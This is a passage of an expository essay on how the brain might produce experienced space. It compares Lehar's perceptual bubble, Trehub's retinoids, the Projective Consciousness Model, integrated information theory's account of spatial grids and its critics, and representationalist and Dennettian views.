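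In this ball, the sides of a long straight road bow outwards around the viewer and meet at a point ahead of her and another behind. They still look straight, according to Lehar, because the grid by which she judges straightness bows in the same way. He uses the same idea to explain why a distant house can look smaller than a near one and yet also the same size. It is hard to see how the grid can explain both. If it hides the bowing, it should hide the shrinking too. To see the house as smaller, the viewer would have to compare it with something other than the grid, and Lehar doesn't say what this would be. (Whether experienced space really has this curved geometry is a question for measurement.)

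Head movements are another problem because the room seems to stay still when someone turns her head. Her brain turns with her head, so the contents of the model would have to move across the brain tissue. Lehar calls this one of the most disturbing facts for any theory of the mechanism. He can describe the ability in terms of storing an object's shape separately from its orientation, but he has no neural mechanism for it. He also admits that nobody has found a brain mechanism for the kind of three-dimensional imaging he proposes, and he takes this as a reason for neuroscientists to look for one.

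He designed the model to describe experience, with variables that stand for perceived surfaces and colours instead of neural firing. This makes it useful as a precise statement of what a theory has to explain. But because he built it to match how things look, that match is not evidence that the brain contains anything like it.

Lehar also separates the spatial question from the question of why the model is conscious. On the second question, he holds that all matter and energy have some very simple form of experience, which becomes human consciousness when organised in the right way. Someone who finds this hard to believe can still accept the rest of his theory.

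### Trehub's retinoids

Arnold Trehub tried to describe the neural mechanism that Lehar's account lacks. He proposed that the brain contains retinoids, layers of neurons that briefly hold a spatial pattern after the input has gone. Different layers represent different distances from the viewer, so a stack of them forms a three-dimensional space.

The system also has a fixed point of origin, which Trehub identifies with the self. This origin marks one location as *here*, which a photograph doesn't do. Conscious Entities' *Retinoid Consciousness* (2011) describes a special retinoid that records where the person takes herself to be in the space she experiences. Other retinoids can model places that don't exist, or let her imagine moving through a place where she isn't.

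Trehub cites an experiment in which a figure moves behind a narrow slit. The viewer gets only a thin slice of the figure at any moment, and the slices arrive one after another at nearly the same place on the retina. Under the right conditions, she still sees a whole figure going past. A good experiment has to prevent her eyes from following the figure, because that would make the slices land side by side on the retina. Since the eye never receives an image of the whole, the brain must keep the slices and put them together. Trehub proposes that a retinoid lays them out side by side. The effect is good evidence for a store that assembles shapes over time, but weaker evidence that the store has a spatial layout, because the brain could also work out the shape from a record of each slice, its time of arrival and the figure's speed.

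The retinoid model also draws support from hemispatial neglect, a condition in which people with brain damage ignore one side of space. *The 'Explanatory Gap'*, a PhilPapers forum post, quotes a paper on the retinoid system that describes a 1978 study by Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzati. The patients had damage where the right temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. Bisiach and Luzzati asked them to imagine standing in Milan's main square, which they knew well, and facing the cathedral. The patients described more on the right of their imagined line of sight than on the left. When they imagined looking from the opposite side, they described buildings they had left out before. They evidently still remembered the whole square, so what they left out depended on where they imagined standing. This fits Trehub's idea of a space organised around the self, but it would also fit a list of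 buildings that the brain sorts into left and right before a damaged process reads it.

Conscious Entities raises a different worry, about mental states with a vague location or none. A sound may seem to come from roughly over there, and it is unclear how a retinoid would represent "roughly". Emotions and meditations are even harder to place in the retinoid's space. This is a serious problem if retinoid activity is supposed to be all of consciousness, but less so if Trehub is only explaining why the visible world looks laid out in space.

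### The projective model

The psychologist David Rudrauf, the mathematician Daniel Bennequin and the philosopher Kenneth Williford developed the Projective Consciousness Model. According to this theory, the brain has an unconscious model of the world that records where things are without reference to any viewpoint. A mathematical transformation then turns this model into a Field of Consciousness, a three-dimensional space that the person experiences in perspective from one point.

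The transformation comes from projective geometry, which studies the properties that stay the same when perspective changes. Straight lines stay straight and lines that cross still cross, but distances and angles can change. The geometry also adds points at infinity, where parallel lines meet, as they do at the vanishing point of a perspective drawing. Unlike a drawing, which is flat, the Field of Consciousness has depth.

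A simple example of such a transformation takes the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*x*, *y*, *z*)/(1 + *z*). Here *x* is the distance to the right, *y* the height and *z* the depth in front of the viewer. Suppose that she stands between two railway rails at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, which are 2 units apart all the way to the horizon. The transformation gives the following:

| Real depth | Gap between the rails in the field | Depth in the field |
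|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| infinite | 0 | 1 |

Infinite depth therefore maps to a plane at depth 1, where the rails meet. The rails are straight in the field. The right-hand rail follows the line *x* = 1 − *z*, whereas in Lehar's ball it would curve. Equal steps along the track take up less room in the field the farther away they are. The first unit of real depth fills half of the field's depth, but the unit from 8 to 9 fills only about a hundredth.

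In *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness*, Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2021) use a slightly more general transformation for their simulated agents. It divides by 1 + *cz*, where *c* is a positive number that they describe as the inverse of a depth of field. The simple example has *c* = 1. If *c* is 0.1, the rails narrow to half their width at a depth of 10 instead of 1, and the transformation maps infinity to a plane at depth 10. They derive this form from four conditions: the agent is at the centre of its own field; its left-right, up-down and front-back axes stay in place; no point in ordinary space appears infinitely far away; and nearby objects keep their normal size.

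To meet the condition about infinity, they let the agent represent only the half of space in front of it. (The formula would divide by zero at *z* = −1/*c*, which is behind the agent.) This version of the field has no place for a voice behind the listener, which is awkward if Chomanski is right that everything a person perceives appears within a single space.

### How the field guides action

In Rudrauf's model, the apparent size of a thing affects how much an agent wants to approach or avoid it. An earlier study had found that people's reported fear of something dangerous in front of them, such as a snake, falls roughly in inverse proportion to its distance. Apparent size in the model falls in a similar way, and at a large distance *z* it is about 1/(*cz*) of the real size, where *c* is a constant. Rudrauf and his colleagues suggest that a feared object is more frightening when it looks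 bigger. They hypothesize that the idea also extends to things people like, but leave testing this to future studies.

An agent can then choose what to do by imagining the view from elsewhere. Suppose it likes an object 9 units ahead and *c* is 1, so the object appears at a tenth of its real size. If the agent imagines moving to 1 unit away, the object appears at half its real size, which makes the imagined position more satisfying. The agent works out these views for its possible moves, sometimes several moves ahead, and picks the action with the lowest expected score. The score rises the further things are from what the agent prefers and the more uncertain it is about them.

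This is a loose version of active inference, the theory that perception and action both reduce the mismatch between an agent's expectations and its sensory input. Its best-known form is Karl Friston's free-energy principle. Rudrauf and his co-authors say that their agents do not follow this principle exactly.

Each agent also keeps a record of its own preferences and its beliefs about what other agents prefer. It updates these beliefs from where the others are and what emotions they express, and it can imagine the scene from another agent's position. The researchers tested this design in four kinds of situation. In the first, an agent had to get past an obstacle by imagining a better place beyond it. The second tested whether agents would approach each other and attend to the same object. In the third, an agent believed that others thought badly of it and avoided them, somewhat as people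 with social anxiety do. In the fourth, an agent could exploit a false belief that it attributed to another. Other settings of the model produced narrow interests like those seen in autism. The researchers also had small Cozmo robots act out the agents' behaviour. In a related proof of concept, *Combining the Projective Consciousness Model and Virtual Humans to assess ToM capacity* (2021) placed such agents in virtual reality as virtual humans, with the aim of testing people's ability to work out what others think and want.

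The simulations show that a program can use a perspectival field to make plausible decisions, but not that it needs one. Since the apparent size of a distant object is roughly proportional to 1/*z*, an agent that skipped the field and calculated 1/*z* from its stored coordinates would usually make the same choices. The researchers also chose the rules and settings with these behaviours in mind. This is normal for a proof of concept, but it means that the results provide little evidence about how people make such decisions.

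The field might be useful in one respect, because it predicts a difference that a rule based on plain distance does not. The formula divides by depth along the line of sight, not by distance. With *c* = 1, a snake 9 units straight ahead shrinks to a tenth of its width, but a snake 9 units directly to one side doesn't get any narrower. If fear depends on apparent size in this field, it should depend on which way a person is facing, even when the snake is equally far away.

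### The Moon illusion

The Moon often looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky, although it spans the same angle at the eye, about half a degree. Rudrauf, Bennequin and Williford (2018), in *The Moon Illusion explained by the Projective Consciousness Model*, argue that the brain frames the two scenes differently. In their account, the transformation is more flexible than the agents' formula, and the brain selects the version of it that makes the best use of the available information.

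Near the horizon, trees, buildings and the ground give plenty of information about depth within a narrow region, so the brain narrows the frame around it. High in the sky there is little depth information, so the brain widens the frame. Suppose, for illustration, that the same stretch of experienced space covers 30 degrees in the narrow frame and 40 degrees in the wide one. A half-degree Moon then fills a sixtieth of that stretch near the horizon and an eightieth high in the sky, so it looks a third wider near the horizon even though its image on the retina is the same size.

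In the best-known rival explanation, the visual system takes the horizon Moon to be farther away and therefore computes a larger size for it. But most people judge the horizon Moon to be both larger and closer, so defenders of this explanation have had to say that people are wrong about the distance their own visual systems have registered. In the projective model, the viewer first sees a large Moon. She may then infer that it is near, because things usually look bigger when they are near, or that it is far away, if other assumptions are stronger. The model can account for both reports, but partly because it doesn't firmly predict either.

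The account explains some other features of the Moon illusion better. The illusion weakens when people close one eye, which removes some of the depth information that would narrow the frame. It occurs in pictures too, which Rudrauf and colleagues explain by saying that viewers adopt a second frame for the space inside the picture. The illusion also weakens when people bend over and look at the Moon between their legs. Rudrauf and colleagues' explanation for this is more complicated and depends on the frame's main directions lying nearly in one plane.

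They tested the model in virtual reality with six people. Each saw a reference moon 2 degrees above the horizon and a target moon at one of several heights, and adjusted the reference moon until the two looked the same size. On average, the target looked smaller the higher it was, but only when the scene included a landscape. The model's curves fitted the average results better than a straight line did, even on measures that penalise extra adjustable parameters (an AIC of −14.73 against −2.76, where lower is better).

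Six people is a very small sample, and a straight line is a weak comparison, since many curves would fit better. The model predicts the dependence on the landscape, but so do theories based on perceived distance. The most distinctive result is that some moons looked slightly oval. Four of the five people who completed this part of the study reported this for moons off to the side, though not consistently. The paper calls this a unique signature of the model, but it also presents a version in which the Moon always looks round, so a round Moon would not have counted against the theory. A stronger test would fix the model's parameters in one scene and use them to predict how large the Moon looks to the same person in another.

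### What the projective model explains

The theory's account of the Moon goes beyond the facts it started from, but its account of perspective does not. Rudrauf and his co-authors chose projective geometry because experience appears to be in perspective, so the convergence of the rails in their field describes this feature of experience and does not predict it. They add a proposal about what the perspective is for. An agent choosing where to go needs to know how things would look from other places, and the projective transformations give it a uniform way to work this out. This is a sensible reason for a brain to compute perspective views, but it does not explain why the computation should feel like anything, since a video game performs a very similar calculation every time it draws a frame.

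Rudrauf and colleagues answer that question separately. They treat the field as a global workspace, which is supposed to make its contents conscious, while the geometry gives them their spatial form. In the terms used earlier, this is an explanation claim without the consciousness claim, and anyone who doubts workspace theories could combine the same geometry with another account of consciousness. The field might even be unconscious in any creatures that planned their movements this way without a workspace.

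The theory also does not settle what the vehicle is like. The agents' formula multiplies lists of coordinates by a small table of numbers, and nothing in the computer has to be arranged like a scene. Lehar would want a separate element for every point, including the empty ones, but Rudrauf's agents need only the points that make up objects. *The Projective Wave Theory of Consciousness* (2024) reports that the theory places its "Projective Geometry Engine" in the frontal cortex, and that its model of the neural process has not been implemented. Until someone builds that model, it is hard to say whether the brain would need a picture-like format to run it.

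The theory's best contribution to the problem of phenomenal space may be its treatment of *here*. In the projective model, the origin is the place from which the agent measures how large, attractive and threatening everything is, and the place it moves when it acts. A "you are here" dot on a shopping-centre map has neither role, and the map has no point of view, so an origin alone is not enough to make a place feel like the viewer's own. This account doesn't depend on a volumetric image, and a defender of Lehar or Trehub could borrow it.

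## Integrated information theory: space as the causal structure of a grid

Lehar's bubble and Rudrauf's field are both models of a scene. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, explains the feeling of space without such a model. It holds that a system's experience depends on how its parts can affect one another, whether or not they represent anything outside the system. A sheet of neurons that had never received a signal from an eye could therefore experience space if it had the right connections.

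### Causes and effects inside a system

IIT theorists start from the claim that every experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, forms a single whole, and has definite limits and internal structure. They then look for a physical counterpart of each of these properties. They define "physical" in terms of cause-effect power, the capacity to affect other things and respond to them. Only the effects that a system has on itself count, because the experience is supposed to exist for the system itself.

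The present state of a few neurons, some firing and some silent, makes certain earlier and later states of the system more likely than others. If the neurons do this jointly, so that cutting them apart would lose part of their cause or effect, that cause and effect are irreducible, and IIT theorists say that the neurons together specify a causal distinction. Distinctions stand in a causal relation when their causes or effects overlap, that is, when they involve some of the same units in the same states. The distinctions and relations together make up the system's cause-effect structure, or Φ-structure. Φ (phi) on its own stands for the amount of integrated information, which IIT theorists take to be the quantity of consciousness.

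A brain contains many overlapping sets of neurons. Under IIT's rule of exclusion, a set is conscious only if it is more irreducible than every other set that overlaps with it.

The theory's central claim is that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure. Every part of the experience, and every relation between parts, should correspond to a distinction or relation in the structure.

This is not a theory of representation. A defender of icons asks what the neurons in visual cortex stand for and in what format, whereas an IIT theorist asks what they can do to each other. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi argue that the brain can't simply inherit spatial structure from the world it represents, because someone who dreams of a starry sky experiences space while cut off from any sky. Past contact with the world may have shaped her brain, but they think the feel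 of the dream must depend on what her brain is like now. (A representationalist could reply that the dream represents a sky that isn't there, as a false sentence can.)

IIT is still a structural account because it explains how an experience feels by its structure. *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention* (Lopez and Montemayor, 2025) points out how much it shares with structuralist theories. Lehar also looked for a structure in the brain that matches experience, but he wanted it to have a value for every point in space. In IIT, a silent neuron contributes to the structure as long as it could fire. Haun and Tononi use this to explain why a completely dark sky looks extended. Disabling the neuron would change the experience, even though a recording would show no activity either way.

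### A row of five units

Haun and Tononi worked out their account on a row of eight units, but five are easier to follow:

```
A — B — C — D — E
```

Each unit is on or off and updates in steps. It has a strong link to itself and weak two-way links to its neighbours. Its chance of being on at the next step is *x*⁵/(¼ + *x*⁵), where *x* is the sum of 1 if the unit is on now and ¼ for each neighbour that is on.

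Suppose that every unit is off, and consider how C and D together affect the next state of C. The calculation treats B as equally likely to be on or off, because B isn't one of the pair. If B is off, C will certainly stay off, and if B is on, C has a 0.4 per cent chance of switching on. On average, C stays off with a probability of 0.998. Now cut the link from D to C, which means treating D as equally likely to be on or off too. With both neighbours on, C would have an 11 per cent chance of switching on, so the average probability that it stays off falls to 0.970. The measure of what the cut loses is

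0.998 × log₂(0.998/0.970) ≈ 0.041.

Other cuts lose more, and irreducibility is measured by the cut that loses least, so this effect scores 0.041. Haun and Tononi then repeat the calculation for every set of units that C and D might affect and keep the highest score, which is 0.081, for the effect on C and D themselves. The best candidate for the cause is also C and D, at 0.052. The distinction as a whole gets the lower of these two scores, 0.052.

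Units that are far apart fail the test. A and D, for example, share no neighbours, so cutting them apart loses nothing. In the row of eight, 133 of the 255 possible subsets passed, which is exactly the number of subsets that never skip more than one unit in a row. By that rule, 26 of the 31 subsets of A to E should pass. They include AC, because A and C both affect B. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the explanation by counting only unbroken stretches such as CDE.

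### From stretches to spots

Haun and Tononi propose that each distinction corresponds to a spot in experience, meaning any region a viewer could pick out. The distinction CDE, for example, has its cause and effect over the same units, C, D and E. They call this reflexivity and match it to a spot's overlap with itself. In their account, three further relations make the spots feel extended.

- Inclusion: CDE includes CD and DE, and BCDE includes CDE. In the sky, a viewer can find smaller spots inside a spot and larger ones around it.
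- Connection: BCD and CDE partly overlap, and the part they share, CD, is a distinction in its own right. Likewise, the area where two spots overlap is also a spot.
- Fusion: BCD and CDE together make up BCDE, which is also a distinction, just as two overlapping spots make up a larger one.

The whole row is an exception because nothing includes it, and so are the single units, which include nothing else. Other spatial properties follow from these relations:

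| Property | What corresponds to it | In the case of CDE |
|---|---|---|
| Region | The distinctions it includes | CD, DE, C, D and E |
| Location | The distinctions that include it | BCDE and ABCDE |
| Size | How many distinctions it includes | Five, compared with two for CD |
| Boundary | The smallest distinctions that partly overlap it | BC |
| Distance from another spot | The smallest distinction that includes both | BCDE for BC, but ABCDE for AB |

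A region's location is given by the larger regions that contain it, much as a postal address places a house by street, town and country. CDE has a boundary on only one side because the row ends at E, and the whole row has no boundary. Haun and Tononi connect the row's lack of a boundary with the fact that people don't see an edge around the visual field with more space beyond it.

One could object that the wiring already contains the distances, since D is two links from B. Haun and Tononi reply that an onlooker has to count the links, whereas BCD is part of the grid's own causal structure. But an onlooker also has to calculate from the same wiring that BCD is irreducible. The reply therefore works only if irreducible causes and effects exist for the system itself in a way that other facts about its wiring don't. IIT theorists assume this from the start, and critics have no reason to grant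 it.

The middle-sized distinctions matter most. If the row had only the five single-unit distinctions, nothing would join them into a field, while ABCDE alone would give an experience with no parts. Even with all six of these distinctions, the points would have no order.

Having many distinctions is not enough either. When Haun and Tononi scrambled the connections among their eight units, the new network had 153 distinctions, but none of them had all three spatial relations. The grid had 133 distinctions, and 117 of them had all three.

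They also tested whether the structure survives a change of state. Switching on four neighbouring units, to imitate a bright patch in a dark sky, left 75 of the 133 distinctions at least partly extended. They describe the result as still generally spatial, but seeing a star doesn't seem to remove nearly half of the spatial relations around it. A larger grid might lose a smaller share, since four units are half of this one.

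### From a row to a visual field

A visual field has at least two dimensions, so Haun and Tononi also modelled a flat sheet in which each unit has six neighbours. They unfolded only a sample of its distinctions, but these had the same three relations. They adapted an idea from topology to explain what makes the structure two-dimensional. Small overlapping spots can cover a line without any point lying under more than two of them, but when they cover a sheet, some points must lie under at least three. A cause-effect structure can have two dimensions in this sense without being physically flat, so folding the cortex, or rearranging its neurons while keeping their connections, would not change the number of dimensions.

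This lets IIT explain why the sky looks undivided although each hemisphere of the brain maps only half of it. Haun and Tononi suggest that the nerve fibres joining the two halves of visual cortex let the space extend across the midline.

To explain why the viewer feels at the centre, proponents of integrated information theory suggest only that other grids, which map the body, have many links to the middle of the visual grid and so mark it as central. Until someone develops this suggestion in detail, Rudrauf and his colleagues have a better account of the viewer's sense of being *here*.

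### Maps and grids

If the links between neighbours produce the feeling of space, two systems could do the same visual task but differ in whether they experience anything. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) built two simulated networks to illustrate this.

Each network had an eye with seven receptors, a "brain" of seven units and four muscle units that turned the eye. Each receptor sent signals to one brain unit. In one network, called a grid, neighbouring brain units also had weak links to each other. The other network, called a map, lacked these links but was otherwise the same.

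A bright dot appeared at the edge of the eye's field of view, and each network had to turn its eye until the dot fell on the middle receptor. Both networks typically managed this within 50 steps, and their median performance over 2,000 runs was indistinguishable. The brain units were retinotopic in both, and an experimenter could decode the dot's position about equally well from either. The main difference was that the grid's units switched on slightly sooner and off slightly later, because their neighbours supported them.

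Grasso and colleagues then calculated the cause-effect structures of the grid and the map. The grid had a single structure with 79 distinctions. The map split into seven separate units, each with one distinction over itself, because its units were not linked. The researchers concluded that a map cannot have spatial experience, however well it performs.

The simulation shows that networks with different causal structures can behave similarly. It can't show that the difference matters for experience, since there is no independent sign that either network has any. Grasso and his colleagues therefore cite anatomical evidence. Visual cortex has dense links between neighbouring cells, whereas the pretectal nuclei, which help to control the eyes from below the cortex, have a map of the retina with few or no such links. Damage to the pretectal nuclei affects visual experience only indirectly. This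 fits the theory, but cortex and pretectum also differ in size, complexity and the areas they connect to. The superior colliculus, another area below the cortex, poses a problem because Haun and Tononi describe it as grid-like. IIT theorists could say that it falls outside the main conscious set, but they would then have to consider whether it has a small spatial experience of its own.

The 2021 paper also contains a thought experiment in which someone shuffles the wires from the receptors to the grid, then shuffles the wires to the muscles to compensate. The eye would follow a moving dot much as before. But the dot would activate units scattered around the grid, so if IIT is right, the dot would seem to jump from place to place.

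This would be very hard to test in a person. If the surgeon also rearranged the connections that control speech, the patient would say that the dot moved smoothly while she experienced it jumping. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, argue that reports are evidence of experience only because people who have experiences can usually report them, so explaining the reports doesn't explain the experience. That is a fair point about what a theory of consciousness should explain, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the patient experiences the dot jumping, because all her behaviour would suggest that she doesn't.

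### Space and time in the 2026 restatement

In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) present the account of space as the first step in a "chemistry of experience". They compare spots to atoms, and inclusion, connection and fusion to the bonds between them. On their account, a spot with no smaller spots inside it would feel like a point, and a spot with no larger ones around it would feel like the whole field. Spots that didn't connect would have no definite distance between them, and if spots didn't fuse, space would feel fragmented. They also say that colours outside any spatial structure would all seem superimposed, as smells do.

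A comparison with time makes the theory more specific. In a row with two-way links, CDE has its cause and effect over the same units. If the links run only one way, its cause is over DE and its effect over CD. Grasso and colleagues identify this difference with the way a moment seems to point away from itself, towards what has just passed, while a place seems to stay where it is. Moments, like places, include, connect and fuse, so the direction of the links separates the two kinds of experience. Under the theory, rewiring a grid as a set of one-way chains should turn an experience of space into one of passing time.

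The account also relies heavily on reflexivity. A distinction in a causal structure is reflexive if its cause and effect overlap, and 18 of the distinctions in Haun and Tononi's scrambled network had no such overlap. In experience, reflexivity seems trivial, because every region and every moment overlaps itself. Grasso and colleagues must therefore mean more than this when they say that a spot "points to" itself, and they explain it as a static, persistent sense of here and there. It is harder to check by introspection whether each spot in the sky has this feature than whether one spot lies inside another.

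They accept that IIT must be tested by experiment. It predicts that changing the connections should alter experienced space even if activity and behaviour stay comparable, and they say that failing to find this would count against the theory. But they admit that calculating the full structure is still impractical, and they describe their treatment of colour, pain and other simple qualities as a proof of concept.

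### Aaronson and the conscious grid

The best-known objection to IIT arises because grids are easy to build. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes Φ as the amount of information that two parts of a system share when the system is divided where they share the least. A network therefore has a high Φ if its parts share a lot of information however one divides it. Engineers can build such networks from simple logic gates. These networks would do nothing intelligent, but if IIT is right, a large enough one would be far more conscious than a person.

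Tononi replied with a 14-page essay called "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider", which Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, quotes and answers. He accepted the conclusion and went further. Aaronson had used a special kind of highly connected network, but Tononi said that an ordinary square grid of XOR gates would be conscious too. (A two-input XOR gate switches on when exactly one of its inputs is on.)

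According to Aaronson, the Φ of a square grid grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates. Cutting a grid of a million gates down the middle severs about a thousand links, so its Φ would be on the order of a thousand. Cutting a single row severs only one link, however long the row is, so its Φ stays tiny. Aaronson concluded that a row of gates would not be conscious even by IIT's standards. However, as Lopez and Montemayor point out, IIT has no absolute threshold for Φ, so an isolated row would presumably have a very faint experience.

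Tononi based his claim that a grid could be conscious on the experience of looking at a blank wall. The viewer is immediately aware of many locations, their order and the distances between them. He argued that some physical mechanism must specify these relations, and that a grid can do so whether its units are on or off. Aaronson replied that a rope also looks structured, since each point on it is to the left or right of others, yet IIT gives a row of gates almost no consciousness. Haun and Tononi's later paper weakens this reply. Their row has a spatial structure, as the rope comparison suggests it should, and a low Φ would limit only how much consciousness goes with it. But then the structure alone can't show that a system is conscious to any great degree, and Haun and Tononi did not calculate Φ for their row.

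Aaronson also argued that a definition of consciousness has to fit the clear cases. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, we should replace the thermometer. He thinks a mesh of XOR gates is as clearly unconscious as boiling water is hot. Tononi answered that scientific theories often overturn common sense, as Copernicus's did, and that we should judge IIT by what it explains about the brain.

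One of Tononi's examples was the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Surgeons can remove it with little effect on a patient's consciousness. IIT explains this by the lack of sideways connections between the cerebellum's modules. Aaronson objected that Tononi was using common sense when it suited him. He argued that if we can't assume a grid of gates is unconscious, we can't assume the cerebellum is either, since it might have its own experience that the patient never knows about.

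A commenter on Aaronson's post replied that Tononi had said only that *our* consciousness doesn't depend on the cerebellum, and patients' reports are evidence of that. This is a good reason to use the cerebellum to test which parts of a human brain contribute to reportable experience, but it doesn't support the claim about grids of logic gates, which can't report anything. To judge that claim, people have only their intuitions and their confidence in IIT, and Aaronson is entitled to trust his intuition more.

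Barrett and his co-authors, who are broadly sympathetic to IIT, try to make the conclusion easier to accept by saying that an idle grid would experience only an empty, unchanging field, with no sense of time. They propose describing consciousness along several dimensions, including the average Φ, how much the structure varies over time and how complex it is. A large idle grid would score highly on the first and very low on the other two. Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* raises the related question of what an "amount" of consciousness could be. Presumably nobody thinks that a grid with ten times a person's Φ would have ten times as many experiences, or experience sounds ten times as loud.

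This makes the grid less impressive but still conscious. The argument also depends on the grid being idle, but gates that keep processing new inputs would change state constantly.

### A case of mistaken identity?

In *The integrated information theory of consciousness: A case of mistaken identity* (2021), Bjorn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf argue that Φ measures how effectively a network with varied parts passes information across the whole network, and that IIT theorists have mistaken this capacity for consciousness. The two might occur together in people without being the same thing.

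The account of space is partly an answer to objections of this kind. If the structure of a grid matched the structure of experienced space in detail, an identity between them would explain the match. But Williford and Rudrauf's own projective model also matches the perspective of experienced space, and they don't conclude that the geometry is identical with the experience. They use a global workspace to explain why the field is conscious. Someone could similarly treat the grid as the source of spatial character in a system that is conscious for some other reason. This would keep the results about inclusion, connection and fusion without implying that logic gates can be conscious, though Tononi would no longer regard it as IIT.

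### Attention and exclusion

Lopez and Montemayor raise a problem from within the theory. When someone attends to the left half of a blank sky, that half seems to stand out, but the right half doesn't disappear. In IIT, standing out should mean having stronger causes and effects, but exclusion allows only the set with the highest score to be conscious. They ask why the right half remains in experience if attention makes the neurons for the left half score higher than those for the right.

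Haun and Tononi simulated attention by making four of the eight units slightly more responsive, lowering a threshold by 10 per cent. Many of the relations involving those units became stronger, while 112 of the 133 distinctions still counted as at least partly extended. This suggests the reply that a stronger region can be part of the winning system without competing with it, because exclusion compares whole candidate systems. The reply succeeds only if the full row remains more irreducible than the four attended units on their own. Haun and Tononi didn't check this because they didn't calculate Φ.

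Lopez and Montemayor also argue that attention helps determine which information enters the conscious part of the brain. They think this explains why a tiger in front of someone looks more detailed than a tiger in her dream, which may have no definite stripes or posture. An IIT theorist could say that the dreaming brain has fewer distinctions and relations. Lopez and Montemayor consider this the most promising answer, but they doubt that anyone can explain why the numbers differ without mentioning input from the world. But IIT allows the world to affect the brain's connections and state, so a theorist can cite this input as a cause of the richer structure without making it part of the experience.

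### Is Φ defined for a brain?

Barrett and his colleagues' most serious objection is that Φ has no definite value for real physical systems. Calculating Φ requires the probability of each next state given only the present state. The model grids meet this condition because a unit's chance of switching on doesn't depend on earlier states, but neurons often don't meet it. A neuron that has just fired is less likely to fire again than one that has been silent for longer, even if both are silent now. If the present state is described only as "silent", the probability of firing also depends on the past.

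A finer description might remove the dependence on the past by including whatever makes the recently active neuron less responsive. But IIT requires comparing every possible way of dividing a system into units, states and time steps, including the coarse ones. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the procedure gives no answer if even one of these descriptions has memory, as typical descriptions of the brain do.

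Barrett and colleagues add that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. Researchers have instead used measures such as the perturbational complexity index, which records how varied the brain's electrical response is after a magnetic pulse. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in quiet wakefulness. Barrett and colleagues count this as a success for research inspired by IIT. But they insist that the index is a proxy for Φ and not an approximation, because nobody can say how close a measurement is to a quantity with no defined value.

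They also note that the account of space doesn't need Φ. In a simple grid, one can find the distinctions by checking which sets of units would lose information if divided. This protects the results about model grids, but not their application to visual cortex. Barrett and colleagues' argument implies that the formula for the cause-effect structure needs the same probabilities as the formula for Φ, so the structure that is supposed to be identical with someone's experience of the sky is also undefined. They suggest that the only solution may be to define the structure by the system's state at a single instant, without reference to past or future states. But then CDE would have neither a cause nor an effect, and Haun and Tononi would need a new account of reflexivity and of everything they build on it.

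## Views on which no internal picture is needed

The theories of Lehar, Rudrauf and Tononi differ in most respects, but all hold that something inside the head has a structure that matches experienced space. Many philosophers think no such structure is needed. As Mandik points out in *Qualia, Space, and Control* (1999), a brain state can represent something eight feet wide without being eight feet wide. If so, a theorist can explain experienced space by what the brain represents, what a person can do or what her brain predicts, without making any claim about the brain's layout.

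### Space as part of what experience represents

Representationalists hold that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents. Michael Tye and Fred Dretske, who are also externalists, add that a brain state represents something outside itself by tracking it. Roughly, a state tracks roundness if round things cause it when the visual system is working as it evolved to. Dretske compares tracking to the way a tree's rings indicate its age. The visual state also has the biological function of indicating roundness, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. According to Morgan's *What the Senses Cannot ‘Say’*, Dretske thinks such a state becomes an experience if it is ready to influence thought and behaviour.

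Tye writes that "phenomenal character is in the world." On his view, when someone sees a tomato, she has an experience of something round because her brain is in a state that round things normally cause. If she hallucinates a tomato, her brain is in the same state without its usual cause, and her experience is still of something round.

The philosopher Adam Pautz, in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, sets out what he considers the best argument for this view, although he rejects its conclusion:

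1. Nobody could have the tomato experience without having an experience of something round.
2. Having an experience of something round depends on tracking round things.
3. So the tomato experience depends on more than the brain.

Premise (2) is attractive because a pattern of neural firing, considered alone, seems no more related to roundness than to any other shape. The account also explains our experience of the dark sky fairly easily. A visual system can track darkness in each direction as well as it tracks light, so the experience also represents the empty places between the stars.

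Externalists can accept that the brain contains icons. Tye has suggested that vision uses something like a large matrix, whose cells contain symbols for the colour, texture and tilt of small patches of surface. But the tracking theory doesn't need the matrix to explain why the sky looks extended. If the brain used the shuffled table of places instead, and each row still tracked the same place, the experience should be the same.

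### Dennett and filling-in

Daniel Dennett objects more generally to inner displays. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argues that many people who reject an immaterial soul still imagine a place in the brain where everything comes together for someone to watch. He calls this the Cartesian theatre. He thinks that once the brain has detected that a surface is red all over, making an inner picture of the surface would serve no purpose, because there is nobody inside the head to look at it.

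Dennett's best-known example is a room wallpapered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. A visitor sees almost at once that they are all Marilyns, although her eyes can make out only a few of them clearly. Dennett doubts that her brain makes hundreds of detailed copies. He thinks it just represents the rest of the wall as more of the same. He treats the blind spot, the part of each eye without receptors, similarly. People don't notice a hole there because the brain ignores the gap, and having no information about a place is different from representing it as empty.

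In *Finding out about filling-in* (1998), Luiz Pessoa, Evan Thompson and Alva Noë replied that Dennett had treated two questions as one. The first is whether neurons fill in missing features, for example by spreading activity inwards from the edge of a surface. This is a matter for experiment, and they thought that some experiments supported neural filling-in. The second is whether this activity would explain why the surface *looks* filled in. Many scientists had assumed that it would, because they expected the neural representation to have the same layout as the experience. Thompson's *Look again* (2006) calls this expectation analytical isomorphism and argues that it confuses vehicles with contents. Neural filling-in could, for example, help the brain work out where one surface stops and another begins, which requires no inner viewer. So evidence for it wouldn't show that there is a Cartesian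 theatre, nor would a failure to find it show that the wall ought to look patchy.

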